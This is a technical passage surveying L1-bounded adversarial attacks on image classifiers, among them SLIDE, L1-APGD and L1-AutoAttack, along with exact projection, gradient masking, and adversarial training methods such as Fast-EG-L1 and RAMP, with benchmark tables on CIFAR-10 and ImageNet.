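
Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) used the Frank–Wolfe algorithm in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* to avoid the projection, which they considered complicated for an L1 ball cut off by the pixel range. In an earlier paper, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, they had called this approach more principled than the elastic-net attack's optimisation.

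At step t, the attack treats the network as linear and finds the valid image x̂⁽ᵗ⁾ within the budget that would raise the loss most. It then averages this image with the current one:

x⁽ᵗ⁾ = (1 − 1/t) x⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ + (1/t) x̂⁽ᵗ⁾

The allowed set is convex, so a weighted average of two allowed images is also allowed. Because the attack moves only to such averages, it never has to project an image back into the set.

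Tramèr and Boneh found that this attack did worse than SLIDE. They attribute this to its shrinking step size, which suits convex problems but gives the early steps too much influence when attacking a deep network. The formula supports this explanation, because it makes the final image the plain average of x̂⁽¹⁾ to x̂⁽ᵀ⁾. The attack computes x̂⁽¹⁾ from the gradient at a random starting point but gives it the same weight as x̂⁽ᵀ⁾. Averaging also leaves less of the budget for each pixel when different steps select different pixels.

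### Projecting onto the ball and the box together

SLIDE returns to the allowed set, which is the part of the L1 ball inside the pixel box, by projecting onto the L1 ball and then clipping. The result depends on the order of these two operations, and Croce and Hein point out that it isn't the nearest allowed point.

Suppose an image has three pixels, x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.5), and the L1 budget is 0.6. A gradient step that moves x to u = (1.5, 0.9, 0.5) changes the first two pixels by 0.6 and 0.4, for a total of 1.0.

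| | Ball, then clip | Exact projection |
|---|---|---|
| Requested change | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | (0.6, 0.4, 0) |
| Amount subtracted from each change | 0.2 | 0 |
| Change after subtracting | (0.4, 0.2, 0) | (0.6, 0.4, 0) |
| Change after clipping | (0.1, 0.2, 0) | (0.1, 0.4, 0) |
| Final image | (1.0, 0.7, 0.5) | (1.0, 0.9, 0.5) |
| Budget used | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The two-stage method shrinks both changes to fit the budget, which leaves an increase of 0.4 on the first pixel. That pixel can rise by only 0.1 before it is white, so clipping discards the other 0.3. The second pixel's change did not need to shrink, because the original changes add up to only 0.5 once clipped, which is within the budget. The exact projection therefore clips the changes without shrinking them. It leaves 0.1 of the budget unused because any further change would move the image away from u.

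A smaller budget requires some shrinking. At ε = 0.4, the exact projection subtracts 0.1 from each requested change before clipping, which gives (0.1, 0.3, 0) and uses the whole budget. The two-stage method subtracts 0.3 and ends at (0.1, 0.1, 0), which uses half the budget.

In general, let rᵢ be the room that pixel value i has left, meaning how far it can move in the requested direction before it reaches 0 or 1. The exact projection changes value i by

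max{ 0, min( |uᵢ − xᵢ| − λ, rᵢ ) }

in that direction. This is the same shrink, reset and clip rule as in the elastic-net attack, but with a threshold λ that depends on the budget. If the clipped changes already fit the budget, λ is 0. Otherwise, λ is the number that makes the changes add up to exactly ε. The two-stage method chooses λ without taking the room into account, so its threshold is often too high.

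Finding λ takes little computation. As λ grows, the total change falls along a line with at most 2d bends. Each value can cause one bend when the pixel range stops limiting its change and another when its change reaches zero. Sorting the bends takes on the order of d log d operations. The algorithm then moves through the sorted list until the total falls to ε and solves a linear equation for λ. Projecting onto the L1 ball alone by sorting takes the same order of time, so accounting for the pixel range exactly adds little computation. *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) had already derived the same rule and found λ by repeatedly halving an interval. Croce and Hein learned of this only after a conference had accepted their paper.

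Croce and Hein prove that the exact projection never uses less of the budget than the two-stage method, and usually uses more when a pixel would leave its range. In their simulations of single steps on random images, when a step changed fewer than about 50 values, as SLIDE's do, the two-stage method landed well inside the ball, while the exact projection stayed on its surface. Both methods leave an image that already satisfies the constraints where it is, so Croce and Hein slightly overstate the problem when they describe part of the allowed set as hidden from the two-stage method. But with that method, large steps keep pulling the attack inwards, away from the region where the strongest perturbations usually are. In their tests on two CIFAR-10 networks, switching to the exact projection improved SLIDE and nearly every other attack they tried.

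The exact projection also lets FMN make progress again in the four-pixel example where clipping made it stall. With the same gradient step and a radius of 0.4, it gives the perturbation (−0.1, +0.228, −0.072, 0) and lowers the margin from 1.2 to 0.64, compared with 0.9 when FMN clips afterwards.

When Shirian and colleagues capped the change to any single value, projecting onto the capped set during the attack preserved up to 88 percentage points more attack success than clipping a finished perturbation. Unlike clipping at the end, projecting during the attack lets it use the lost budget on other pixels.

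### The best step inside the box

The box also changes the steepest step. If the loss is linear near the current image, with gradient w, the best step follows the same greedy rule as the L1 attack in the four-pixel example with the box. It moves the value with the largest |wᵢ| to the end of its range, then the value with the next largest, and so on until the budget runs out. Using any of that budget on a value with a smaller |wᵢ| would raise the loss by less.

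Kang and colleagues had already used this rule to find the target image in each Frank–Wolfe step. Croce and Hein proved that the rule is optimal and calculated how many values it changes on average.

The calculation assumes that pixel values are independent and evenly distributed between 0 and 1, so the room left in any given direction has the same distribution. The greedy step changes more than m values only if the room in the first m adds up to less than ε. The expected number of changed values is therefore the sum, over m = 0, 1, 2 and so on, of the probability that m random numbers between 0 and 1 add up to less than ε.

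For all but very small budgets, this sum is close to 2ε + 2/3. At ε = 12 it is 24.67, compared with one value without the box. This partly justifies SLIDE's denser steps, but a fixed share can't be right for every image because the best number depends on both the gradient and the pixel values.

### How L1-APGD sets its own steps

Changing about 25 values at a time would still be slow in an attack with only 100 iterations. Croce and Hein's attack, L1-APGD, therefore starts by changing many values at each step and changes fewer as it runs. It takes the same basic step as SLIDE, but it uses the exact projection and also adjusts the step size.

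The first steps change a fifth of all values, which is 614 on CIFAR-10. The initial step size equals the whole budget, so at ε = 12 each selected value moves by about 0.02, or five grey levels. After every 4% of the iterations, L1-APGD makes two adjustments:

- It counts how many values differ from the original in the best image so far, and sets the number of values to change per step to two thirds of that count.
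- If this number has fallen by no more than 5% since the last adjustment, it divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of ε/10. If the number has fallen further, it resets the step size to ε and continues from the best image.

If the best image so far differs from the original in 600 values, the next steps change 400 values each. If later images concentrate the perturbation on fewer values, each step changes fewer values too. Once the number of perturbed values stops falling, a smaller step size allows finer adjustments. The algorithm doesn't set a final number of values to change per step, but by the end it is typically around 2ε, close to the theoretical figure for the greedy step.

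Adapting the steps matters because SLIDE's best fixed share varies between networks. The table shows the robust accuracy of three CIFAR-10 networks after one run of 100 iterations at ε = 12. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Carmon and colleagues trained their network against L∞ attacks, and Croce and Hein trained theirs against L1 attacks. Xiao and colleagues' network has a defence that disrupts gradients.

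| Network | SLIDE, 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% | 10% | L1-APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 41.4% | 29.9% | 19.7% | 24.2% | 64.4% | 13.1% |
| Croce and Hein | 74.5% | 70.1% | 66.6% | 64.4% | 65.7% | 61.3% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 28.2% | 30.1% | 33.3% | 36.1% | 45.4% | 41.4% |

L1-APGD beat SLIDE on 11 of the 12 networks tested, even when SLIDE used the best of the five shares. The exception was the network of Xiao and colleagues.

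The results in the table come from a version of L1-APGD that runs in three phases. The strongest perturbations usually lie on the edges and corners of the allowed set, and an attack confined to that set may need many iterations to find them. Because these points lie inside a larger ball, L1-APGD spends the first 30% of its iterations within a budget of 3ε, the next 30% within 2ε and the last 40% within ε. Each time the budget shrinks, it projects the current result onto the smaller set and continues from there.

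On the two networks that Croce and Hein examined in detail, the attack worked better with the three phases than when it ran entirely within ε. Even without the phases, L1-APGD was more effective after 25 iterations than SLIDE was after 100.

### Combining attacks in L1-AutoAttack

A single attack can fail even when the classifier is not robust. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020 for L2 and L∞, reduces this risk by running four different attacks with fixed settings and counting an image as robust only if all of them fail. The L1 version combines two forms of L1-APGD, a targeted form of FAB, and a black-box attack.

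The two forms of L1-APGD maximise different losses. One uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, whose gradient can vanish when a network is very confident. The other targets particular wrong classes in turn. Its loss is a difference between logits divided by the spread of the top logits, so multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change it.

The black-box part adapts the Square Attack, a random search that Andriushchenko and colleagues designed for L2 and L∞. At each iteration, it picks two square windows in the image, removes the perturbation from one and gives the other that budget, plus some of any unused budget. It then triples the whole perturbation, applies the exact projection and keeps the result if the margin has fallen. Tripling matters because the projection subtracts the same amount from every change, which removes small changes and keeps large ones. The L2 and L∞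 versions rescale perturbations to their own balls and clip them, but doing the same with the L1 ball worked poorly.

With 5,000 queries per image, the L1 Square Attack beat the Pointwise attack and zeroth-order ADMM on all 12 networks. On Carmon and colleagues' network, robust accuracy was 34.5% against the Square Attack, 60.8% against Pointwise and 64.1% against ADMM. ADMM usually found an adversarial example, but couldn't bring the L1 distance below 12 within 5,000 queries. Croce and Hein had to adapt ADMM from its L2 version because no L1 code was available, so another implementation might do better.

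The next table shows what each part of L1-AutoAttack achieved by itself.

| Part | Effort per image | Croce and Hein's network | Carmon and colleagues' | Xiao and colleagues' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1-APGD, cross-entropy | 5 runs of 100 iterations | 60.8% | 9.9% | 32.2% |
| L1-APGD, logit difference | 5 runs of 100 iterations | 60.8% | 9.9% | 33.4% |
| FAB, targeted | 9 runs of 100 iterations | 65.9% | 21.5% | 78.6% |
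| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 71.8% | 34.5% | 20.2% |
| All four | | 60.3% | 8.3% | 16.9% |

On ordinary networks, L1-APGD alone is nearly as effective as the full set of attacks. Adding FAB and the Square Attack to the two forms of L1-APGD lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points on 11 of the 12 networks, but by more than 10 points on Xiao and colleagues' network.

### Robust accuracy on twelve networks

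Croce and Hein compared L1-AutoAttack with earlier attacks on 12 networks, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and ε = 12. They trained one of the networks themselves with L1-APGD. Madaan and colleagues trained one against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together, and Maini and colleagues trained two, with the AVG and MSD methods. The other eight had defences against L2 or L∞ attacks and came from Augustin, Engstrom, Rice, Xiao, Kim and Carmon, each with colleagues, and from Xu and Yang.

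Every attack had a generous iteration budget. The elastic-net attack ran nine search steps of 1,000 iterations each, ALMA ran 1,000 iterations, and SLIDE and the Brendel–Bethge attack each ran ten times with 100 iterations per run. The table gives robust accuracy as a percentage.

| Network | Defence | No attack | Elastic-net | ALMA | SLIDE | Brendel–Bethge | L1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
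| Croce and Hein | L1 | 87.1 | 63.3 | 61.4 | 65.9 | 59.9 | 60.3 |
| Madaan | L1, L2, L∞ | 82.0 | 54.5 | 54.3 | 55.1 | 51.9 | 51.9 |
| Maini, AVG | L1, L2, L∞ | 84.6 | 50.0 | 49.7 | 52.3 | 49.0 | 46.8 |
| Maini, MSD | L1, L2, L∞ | 82.1 | 50.1 | 49.8 | 51.7 | 47.7 | 46.5 |
| Augustin | L2 | 91.1 | 46.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 32.9 | 31.0 |
| Engstrom, L2 | L2 | 91.5 | 36.4 | 34.7 | 30.6 | 27.5 | 26.9 |
| Rice | L2 | 89.1 | 33.9 | 32.4 | 28.1 | 24.2 | 24.0 |
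| Xiao | L∞ | 79.4 | 34.4 | 75.0 | 22.5 | 59.3 | 16.9 |
| Kim | L∞ | 81.9 | 24.4 | 22.9 | 19.9 | 15.7 | 15.1 |
| Carmon | L∞ | 90.3 | 26.2 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 10.4 | 8.3 |
| Xu and Yang | L∞ | 83.8 | 18.1 | 14.5 | 13.9 | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| Engstrom, L∞ | L∞ | 88.7 | 12.5 | 10.0 | 8.7 | 5.9 | 4.9 |

On the four networks in the table that were trained with L1 attacks, the robust accuracy measured with the elastic-net attack alone was within 4 percentage points of the L1-AutoAttack result. On the other eight, it was 8 to 18 points higher. Carmon and colleagues' network, one of these eight, had a robust accuracy of 26.2% under the elastic-net attack, more than three times the 8.3% under L1-AutoAttack. For Croce and Hein's network, which was trained with L1 attacks, the difference was only 3 points.

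A weak attack can therefore also rank networks wrongly. Carmon and colleagues' network looked slightly more robust than Kim and colleagues' under the elastic-net attack, at 26.2% versus 24.4%. It was clearly less robust under L1-AutoAttack, at 8.3% versus 15.1%.

More iterations would not necessarily have strengthened the elastic-net attack. With 100 iterations per search step, it reduced the accuracy of Carmon and colleagues' network to 25.1%, slightly lower than with 1,000. Tuning might have helped, since Croce and Hein ran the attack only at β = 0.01.

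L1-AutoAttack did not find every adversarial example. The Brendel–Bethge attack did slightly better on Croce and Hein's own network. They think this is because the network learned to resist L1-APGD in particular. They also combined five other attacks (elastic-net, ALMA, SLIDE, Brendel–Bethge and Pointwise), counting an image as broken if any of the five succeeded. This combination did better than L1-AutoAttack on four of the 12 networks, by at most 0.7 points, but it used more than twice the computation. L1-AutoAttack did better on seven networks, and the two were equal on one. This close agreement suggests that the figures are near the true robust accuracy, but all the attacks could still miss the same images.

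The random choice of 1,000 test images can also shift each figure by up to about 3 points. The difference between Maini and colleagues' two networks, for example, is too small to rank them. Differences between attacks on the same network are more reliable because every attack used the same images.

L1-AutoAttack also lowered robust accuracy more than the elastic-net attack on larger images and at other budgets. On an L∞-trained ImageNet network at ε = 60, robust accuracy was 9.6% against the elastic-net attack and 4.4% against L1-AutoAttack. On Carmon and colleagues' network at the smaller budget of 8, the figures were 37.8% and 21.1%.

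L1-APGD is also faster. A 100-iteration run on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images took 27 seconds, compared with 149 seconds for the Brendel–Bethge attack and 105 for the elastic-net attack, which ran 100 iterations in each of its nine search steps. On ImageNet, the Brendel–Bethge attack took about an hour and L1-APGD about four minutes.

### When gradients mislead

L1-AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't use gradients because gradients are unreliable against some defences. One example is Xiao and colleagues' k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the strongest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the image can alter which activations are kept, making the network's output jump, so the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of a slightly larger change.

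Without an attack, the network classified 79.4% of images correctly. FAB lowered accuracy only to 78.6% and ALMA to 75.0%, so either attack alone would have made the network look almost perfectly robust. The Square Attack, a black-box method, lowered it to 20.2%. An attacker who can read gradients has strictly more information than one who can't, so when a black-box attack does better, gradient masking is a likely cause. On every other network in the comparison, the Square Attack left robust accuracy at least 10 points higher than L1-AutoAttack did.

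FAB was less affected than some other attacks by gradient masking on the Madry model, probably because it uses only the gradient's direction. Using only the direction helps when a defence shrinks the gradient, but not when the direction is unreliable, as it probably is here.

Tramèr and Boneh traced the gradient masking in L∞-trained MNIST networks like the Madry model to the first layer, where the main filters respond only to pixels brighter than about 0.3 or 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are black, so these filters are off and their gradient is zero. Raising a pixel above 0.3 could switch a filter on and change the prediction, but the gradient doesn't indicate which pixel to raise. An L∞ attack with a limit of 0.3 rarely crosses these thresholds, so the masking doesn't hinder it.

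At an L1 budget of 10, a network with gradient masking had a robust accuracy of 66.9% against SLIDE, even with 40 restarts, but only 15.0% against the Pointwise attack, which uses no gradients. Combining both attacks with the elastic-net attack reduced its robust accuracy to 12.1%. On networks without masking, SLIDE was the stronger attack. An undefended MNIST network had a robust accuracy of 13.0% against SLIDE and 72.1% against the Pointwise attack.

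### Reported and re-measured accuracy

The original papers had reported robust accuracy under L1 attacks for five of the 12 networks, and Croce and Hein compared these figures with their own.

| Network | Reported | L1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 81.2% | 15.1% |
| Xu and Yang | 59.6% | 7.6% |
| Madaan and colleagues | 55.0% | 51.9% |
| Maini and colleagues, AVG | 54.0% | 46.8% |
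| Maini and colleagues, MSD | 53.0% | 46.5% |

The reported figures ranked the networks mostly in the wrong order. The two with the highest reported robustness had not trained on L1 attacks and lost most of that robustness on re-evaluation, while the three that had trained on L1 attacks lost only 3 to 8 points.

The comparison for Kim and colleagues is less direct than the others. They could not share their original networks for privacy reasons, so Croce and Hein retrained one with the published code. The retrained network matched the original's robust accuracy under L∞ attacks, but not its accuracy on unaltered images. That mismatch is unlikely to account for a drop of 66 points.

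### Where L1-APGD can still fall short

L1-APGD is still used. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), for example, uses it to generate L1 attacks during training. But other 2026 experiments show that it sometimes misses adversarial examples that exist within its budget.

Shirian and colleagues attacked an undefended vision transformer on ImageNet with an L1 budget of 20. L1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images, SLIDE on 71.1% and FMN on 76.0%. When they also capped the change to any single value at 4/255, L1-APGD's success rate rose to 67.3%. Every adversarial example found under this cap was also allowed without it, so the uncapped attack must have missed some. The cap probably helped by steering the search towards perturbations that were easier to find.

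This result doesn't hold for all networks. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a budget of 4, L1-APGD and FMN both succeeded on 96.0% of images, ahead of SLIDE's 90.8%. The experiments also tested L1-APGD alone, not the full L1-AutoAttack, whose other attacks might have found the adversarial examples that L1-APGD missed. Still, a gap of more than 12 points between L1-APGD and FMN is a reason to add a minimum-norm attack such as FMN when evaluating transformers.

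L1-APGD also doesn't necessarily find the perturbations that change the fewest values. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares it with a Frank–Wolfe attack that uses the L1.01 norm, which is very close to L1. The Frank–Wolfe attack changed fewer values on most networks, although L1-APGD's perturbations were sparser by another measure. The differences were partly due to the algorithms, not just the norms.

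## Training classifiers to withstand L1 attacks

Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, produced the network with the highest L1 robust accuracy in Croce and Hein's comparison. But the method fails more easily under L1 than under L2 or L∞, because a network can learn to resist the attack it trains on and remain vulnerable to other attacks with the same budget.

### A minimum over a maximum

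Adversarial training looks for the network weights θ that solve

minimise over θ the sum, over all training images x, of max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ).

S is the set of allowed perturbations and L is the training loss. The attacker chooses δ from S to maximize L, and the defender trains the classifier to minimize the resulting loss. Each training update first runs an attack to find a δ with a high loss, then holds δ fixed and takes an ordinary training step on x + δ.

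*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) uses Danskin's theorem to justify holding δ fixed, even though the best δ changes with the weights. Under this theorem, the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient of the loss at the point that attains the maximum. The theorem requires the exact maximum, but an attack on a deep network only approximates it.

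Training against a ten-step attack takes about eleven times as many gradient computations as ordinary training, ten for the attack and one for the weight update. An attack that needs less computation saves time, but if it is too weak, the training loss can fall without the network becoming robust.

### Catastrophic overfitting

In catastrophic overfitting, a network still resists the attack used in training, even on test images, but loses nearly all its robustness to a stronger attack with the same budget. This usually happens suddenly during training. Earlier work had described it for L∞ training with a single-step attack, but Croce and Hein observed it in L1 training even with a ten-step attack.

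A CIFAR-10 network was trained at ε = 12 with SLIDE, which changed 1% of an image's values at each step. At first, the network resisted both SLIDE and a 100-step L1-APGD attack. After about 4,000 training updates, its robust accuracy against L1-APGD fell almost to zero, but its accuracy against SLIDE stayed high, so testing with SLIDE alone would have missed the failure.

Maini and colleagues had a similar failure. Their L1-trained CIFAR-10 network did reasonably well against the L1 attack used in its training, but its robust accuracy was only 7.9% when they added attacks that don't use gradients. Their L∞-trained and L2-trained networks, which were trained without L1 attacks, reached 16.0% and 46.6%.

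In Croce and Hein's experiment, changing 5% of the values per step instead of 1% prevented the collapse, but robust accuracy reached only about 50%, which they attribute to SLIDE being a weaker attack at that setting. Training a ResNet-18 with ten steps of L1-APGD also prevented the collapse and produced the network that reached 60.3% robust accuracy under L1-AutoAttack. At a budget of 8, its robust accuracy was 70.6%. At a budget of 16, which is larger than the training budget, its accuracy was 50.6% after one run of L1-APGD.

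### Whether fixed sparsity causes the collapse

Croce and Hein suspect that standard L1 attacks always produce perturbations with nearly the same sparsity, so the network never trains on the rest of the L1 ball. Ten SLIDE steps that each change 31 values can alter at most 310 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, but the L1 budget also allows small changes to every value. Such spread-out perturbations are a threat too, since Shirian and colleagues found that L1 attacks on undefended networks keep most of their success when no single value can change much.

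Croce and Hein left a proper test of this idea to future work, and their experiments don't isolate the cause. L1-APGD varies the sparsity of its steps, but it also uses the exact projection and adjusts its step size. The 5% version of SLIDE avoided the collapse even though its sparsity was fixed, so varying the sparsity may not be necessary if the perturbations are dense enough.

Tramèr and Boneh came closer to a direct test in 2019. Their networks also overfitted when SLIDE changed a fixed share of the values. Drawing the share at random between 0.5% and 20% for each attack solved the problem. They also raised the number of attack steps from 10 to 20 because the attack was too weak with 10. They published no figures for the failed runs.

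Work on other attacks gives indirect support. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports that perturbations of fixed size and direction worsen catastrophic overfitting in single-step training, and that more varied perturbations improve robustness across architectures and datasets.

The problem is worse under L0, where the attack has to choose which values to change. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) trace the collapse in L0 training to single-step attacks that choose poor locations. They also found that the loss varies more sharply in L0 training than in L1, L2 or L∞ training, and they smooth it with soft labels and a modified loss. They report that fast training methods designed for the other norms don't adequately prevent the L0 collapse, so a remedy that works under L1 may fail for sparser attacks.

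### Fast-EG-L1

Jiang, Liu and colleagues trace the L1 collapse to coordinate descent, meaning steps that change only the values with the largest gradient entries. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2023), they argue that these steps are strongly biased towards sparse perturbations, which can leave the network vulnerable to denser ones. Their method, Fast-EG-L1, takes a single Euclidean gradient step instead:

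δ ← project( δ + α · ∇L / ‖∇L‖₂ )

The step changes every value in proportion to its gradient entry. The projection onto the L1 ball then removes the smallest changes. The number of values that remain changed therefore depends on each image's gradient and is not a fraction fixed in advance.

The step length α is √ε, or 3.46 at ε = 12. This is the L2 length of a perturbation that changes twelve values by 1 each. During training, the L1 ball has a radius of 24, twice the budget used for testing.

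The table compares training methods by robust accuracy under AutoAttack and by training time. L1-APGD takes several attack steps per update. The other methods are faster, and most were first developed for L∞ training.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, ε = 12 | Hours | CIFAR-100, ε = 6 | ImageNet-100, ε = 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1-APGD | 55.8% | 2.58 | 42.2% | – |
| Fast-EG-L1 | 50.3% | 0.67 | 38.0% | 46.7% |
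| NuAT | 48.4% | 1.01 | 36.5% | 45.8% |
| ATTA | 46.6% | 0.67 | 33.7% | – |
| N-FGSM | 44.2% | 0.65 | 35.8% | 30.3% |
| FGSM-RS | 36.3% | 0.76 | 33.2% | 36.6% |

On CIFAR-10, Fast-EG-L1 trained almost four times as fast as L1-APGD, but its robust accuracy was 5.5 percentage points lower. It was the most robust of the fast methods on all three datasets, although its lead over NuAT was only one to two points. The L1-APGD result is below Croce and Hein's 60.3%, so differences in the training setup can matter about as much as the choice between these methods.

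The larger training budget is essential. When Jiang and colleagues trained at the test budget of 12, robust accuracy was 38.2% and accuracy on unaltered images was 69.7%. Raising the training budget to 18 increased them to 48.9% and 78.4%. Robust accuracy peaked at 24 and fell slightly at 30 and 36. Projecting onto a larger ball shrinks the perturbation less, so more of its small changes remain. That fits the sparsity explanation, but a larger budget also makes the attack stronger, which could help by itself.

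### Why L1 and L∞ robustness can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh prove that for some data no classifier can resist both L1 and L∞ attacks. Their example has two equally likely classes, +1 and −1, and two kinds of features:

- One strong feature, x₀, equals the class label with probability p₀ and its opposite otherwise.
- Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with variance 1. Its mean is +η for class +1 and −η for class −1, where η shrinks like 1/√d.

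Suppose p₀ = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.02. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the class, but the sum of the weak features has a mean of ±200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class 97.7% of the time.

An L∞ attack with a budget of 2η = 0.04 can shift every weak feature from one class's distribution to the other's, but it barely changes the strong feature. An L1 attack with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from 1 to −1, but it can move the sum of the weak features by only 2. The table shows how two simple classifiers perform.

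| Classifier uses | No attack | L∞ attack | L1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

Combining the strong and weak features can't solve the problem. An L∞ attack can shift the weak features of examples from class +1 so that they point to −1, while the strong feature still points to +1. An L1 attack that flips the strong feature of examples from class −1 produces exactly the same distribution. A classifier that labels a share p of such examples +1 is right on a share p of the first group and 1 − p of the second. The same holds with the classes swapped, so the accuracies under these two attacks add up to 100%. Their average can't exceed 50%, which a classifier that always gives the same answer also achieves.

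The proof depends on budgets just large enough for each attack to make an input look like the other class. Tramèr and Boneh caution that the distributions it uses are much simpler than real data. Real images may contain features that remain useful under both attacks.

They found a milder conflict when they trained CIFAR-10 networks with an L∞ budget of 4/255 and an L1 budget of 7.8. An image counts in the last column only if no attack of either kind succeeds.

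| Training attacks | L∞ | L1 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 only | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, average loss | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, worse loss | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

If the two kinds of robustness didn't conflict, one network could have matched the best single-norm results and reached 66.2% jointly, but the best result was five points lower. Both jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so much of the difficulty lay in generalising to new ones. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorised more because they couldn't find features robust to both attacks.

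Attackers can also combine L∞ and L1 changes, using part of the L∞ budget and the remaining share of the L1 budget. Against a linear classifier, such mixtures are no stronger than the better of the two attacks on its own. Against the network trained on the higher of the two attacks' losses, they lowered joint accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

On MNIST, the joint result was much worse. Networks trained separately for each norm reached 91.1% under L∞, 78.5% under L1 and 71.8% under L2, but the best joint accuracy was 52.4%. Part of the drop came from gradient masking. The jointly trained networks learned brightness thresholds, as the L∞-trained ones did, which kept the training loss low although the networks were still vulnerable. Training on attacks that don't use gradients might help, but it would take a lot of computation.

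### Average, worst-case and steepest-descent training

Joint accuracy over L1, L2 and L∞ is the share of images that survive attacks in all three norms. It can't exceed the lowest of the three separate accuracies. Maini and colleagues compared three ways to train for it:

- AVG attacks each image once per norm and trains on the average loss.
- MAX runs the same attacks but trains only on the one with the highest loss.
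- Multi steepest descent (MSD) builds a single perturbation. At each step, it tries an L1, an L2 and an L∞ move from the current δ, projects each result onto its own ball, and keeps the one with the highest loss.

MSD can switch norms during an attack. An L∞ step may change the whole image in a useful direction, and a later L1 step can concentrate the perturbation on a few values. AVG and MAX run the attacks for each norm separately, so one attack cannot build on the perturbation from another.

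In Maini and colleagues' tests, MSD had the highest joint accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it reached 47.0%, compared with 40.6% for AVG and 34.9% for MAX. On MNIST it reached 58.4%, while MAX reached 42.1% and AVG 34.9%. MSD was also easier to tune. It exceeded 50% on MNIST in around 40% of the settings they tried, while MAX exceeded 40% in only a tenth.

Most of MSD's advantage on CIFAR-10 disappeared in later tests. Croce and Hein measured an L1 accuracy of 46.5% for the published MSD network, so its joint accuracy must be below the reported 47.0%. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) compares newer training runs of all three methods, along with methods that choose one attack at random to save time. SAT chooses among L1, L2 and L∞, and E-AT chooses between L1 and L∞. The figures are averages over five runs of a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack at the standard budgets.

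| Training method | No attack | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% |
| AVG | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
| MAX | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% |
| E-AT | 82.2% | 42.7% | 67.5% | 53.6% | 42.4% |
| RAMP | 81.2% | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 44.6% |

MAX and MSD now perform equally well. MAX had an L1 accuracy of only 39.4% in Maini and colleagues' version, possibly because the L1 attack used during training was weaker.

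L∞ attacks limit joint accuracy for every method in the table. The three methods with the highest joint accuracy achieve it by resisting L∞ attacks better than the others, but all three have lower L1 accuracy. RAMP's joint accuracy is 4.2 points higher than SAT's, while its L1 accuracy is 5.7 points lower. RAMP leads MAX by only 0.6 points in joint accuracy, which is about the size of the variation between runs.

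### Fine-tuning robust networks

*Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models* introduces E-AT and also uses it to fine-tune networks that already resist attacks in one norm. Fine-tuning takes much less computation than training from scratch, but the network can lose its original robustness. Jiang and Singh found that an L∞-trained network loses much of its L∞ robustness after being fine-tuned with L1 attacks or E-AT for one epoch, a single pass through the training images.

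RAMP is meant to prevent this by making the network respond similarly to both attacks. For each image, it generates an L1 and an L∞ adversarial example and trains on the one with the higher loss. If the network classifies the L∞ example correctly, RAMP also penalises differences between its predictions for the two examples. When training from scratch, RAMP compares the weight updates from ordinary and adversarial training in each layer and adds part of the ordinary update where the two point in similar directions. This should preserve accuracy on unaltered images.

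The next table compares the two methods on networks first trained against L∞ attacks. The first two networks had extra training data. The ImageNet budgets are 255 for L1, 2 for L2 and 4/255 for L∞.

| Network | Fine-tuning | No attack | L∞ | L1 | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | E-AT | 89.6% | 54.4% | 58.0% | 51.6% |
| | RAMP | 90.6% | 54.7% | 57.9% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 (Carmon) | E-AT | 89.3% | 51.8% | 53.3% | 47.9% |
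| | RAMP | 89.2% | 55.9% | 55.7% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 (Engstrom) | E-AT | 85.3% | 46.5% | 45.3% | 41.6% |
| | RAMP | 84.3% | 47.0% | 46.5% | 43.3% |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S | E-AT | 68.4% | 38.1% | 23.8% | 23.4% |
| | RAMP | 66.0% | 35.7% | 30.0% | 29.1% |

Fine-tuning raised L1 robust accuracy above 45% on Carmon and colleagues' network and on Engstrom and colleagues', from 8.3% and 4.9%.

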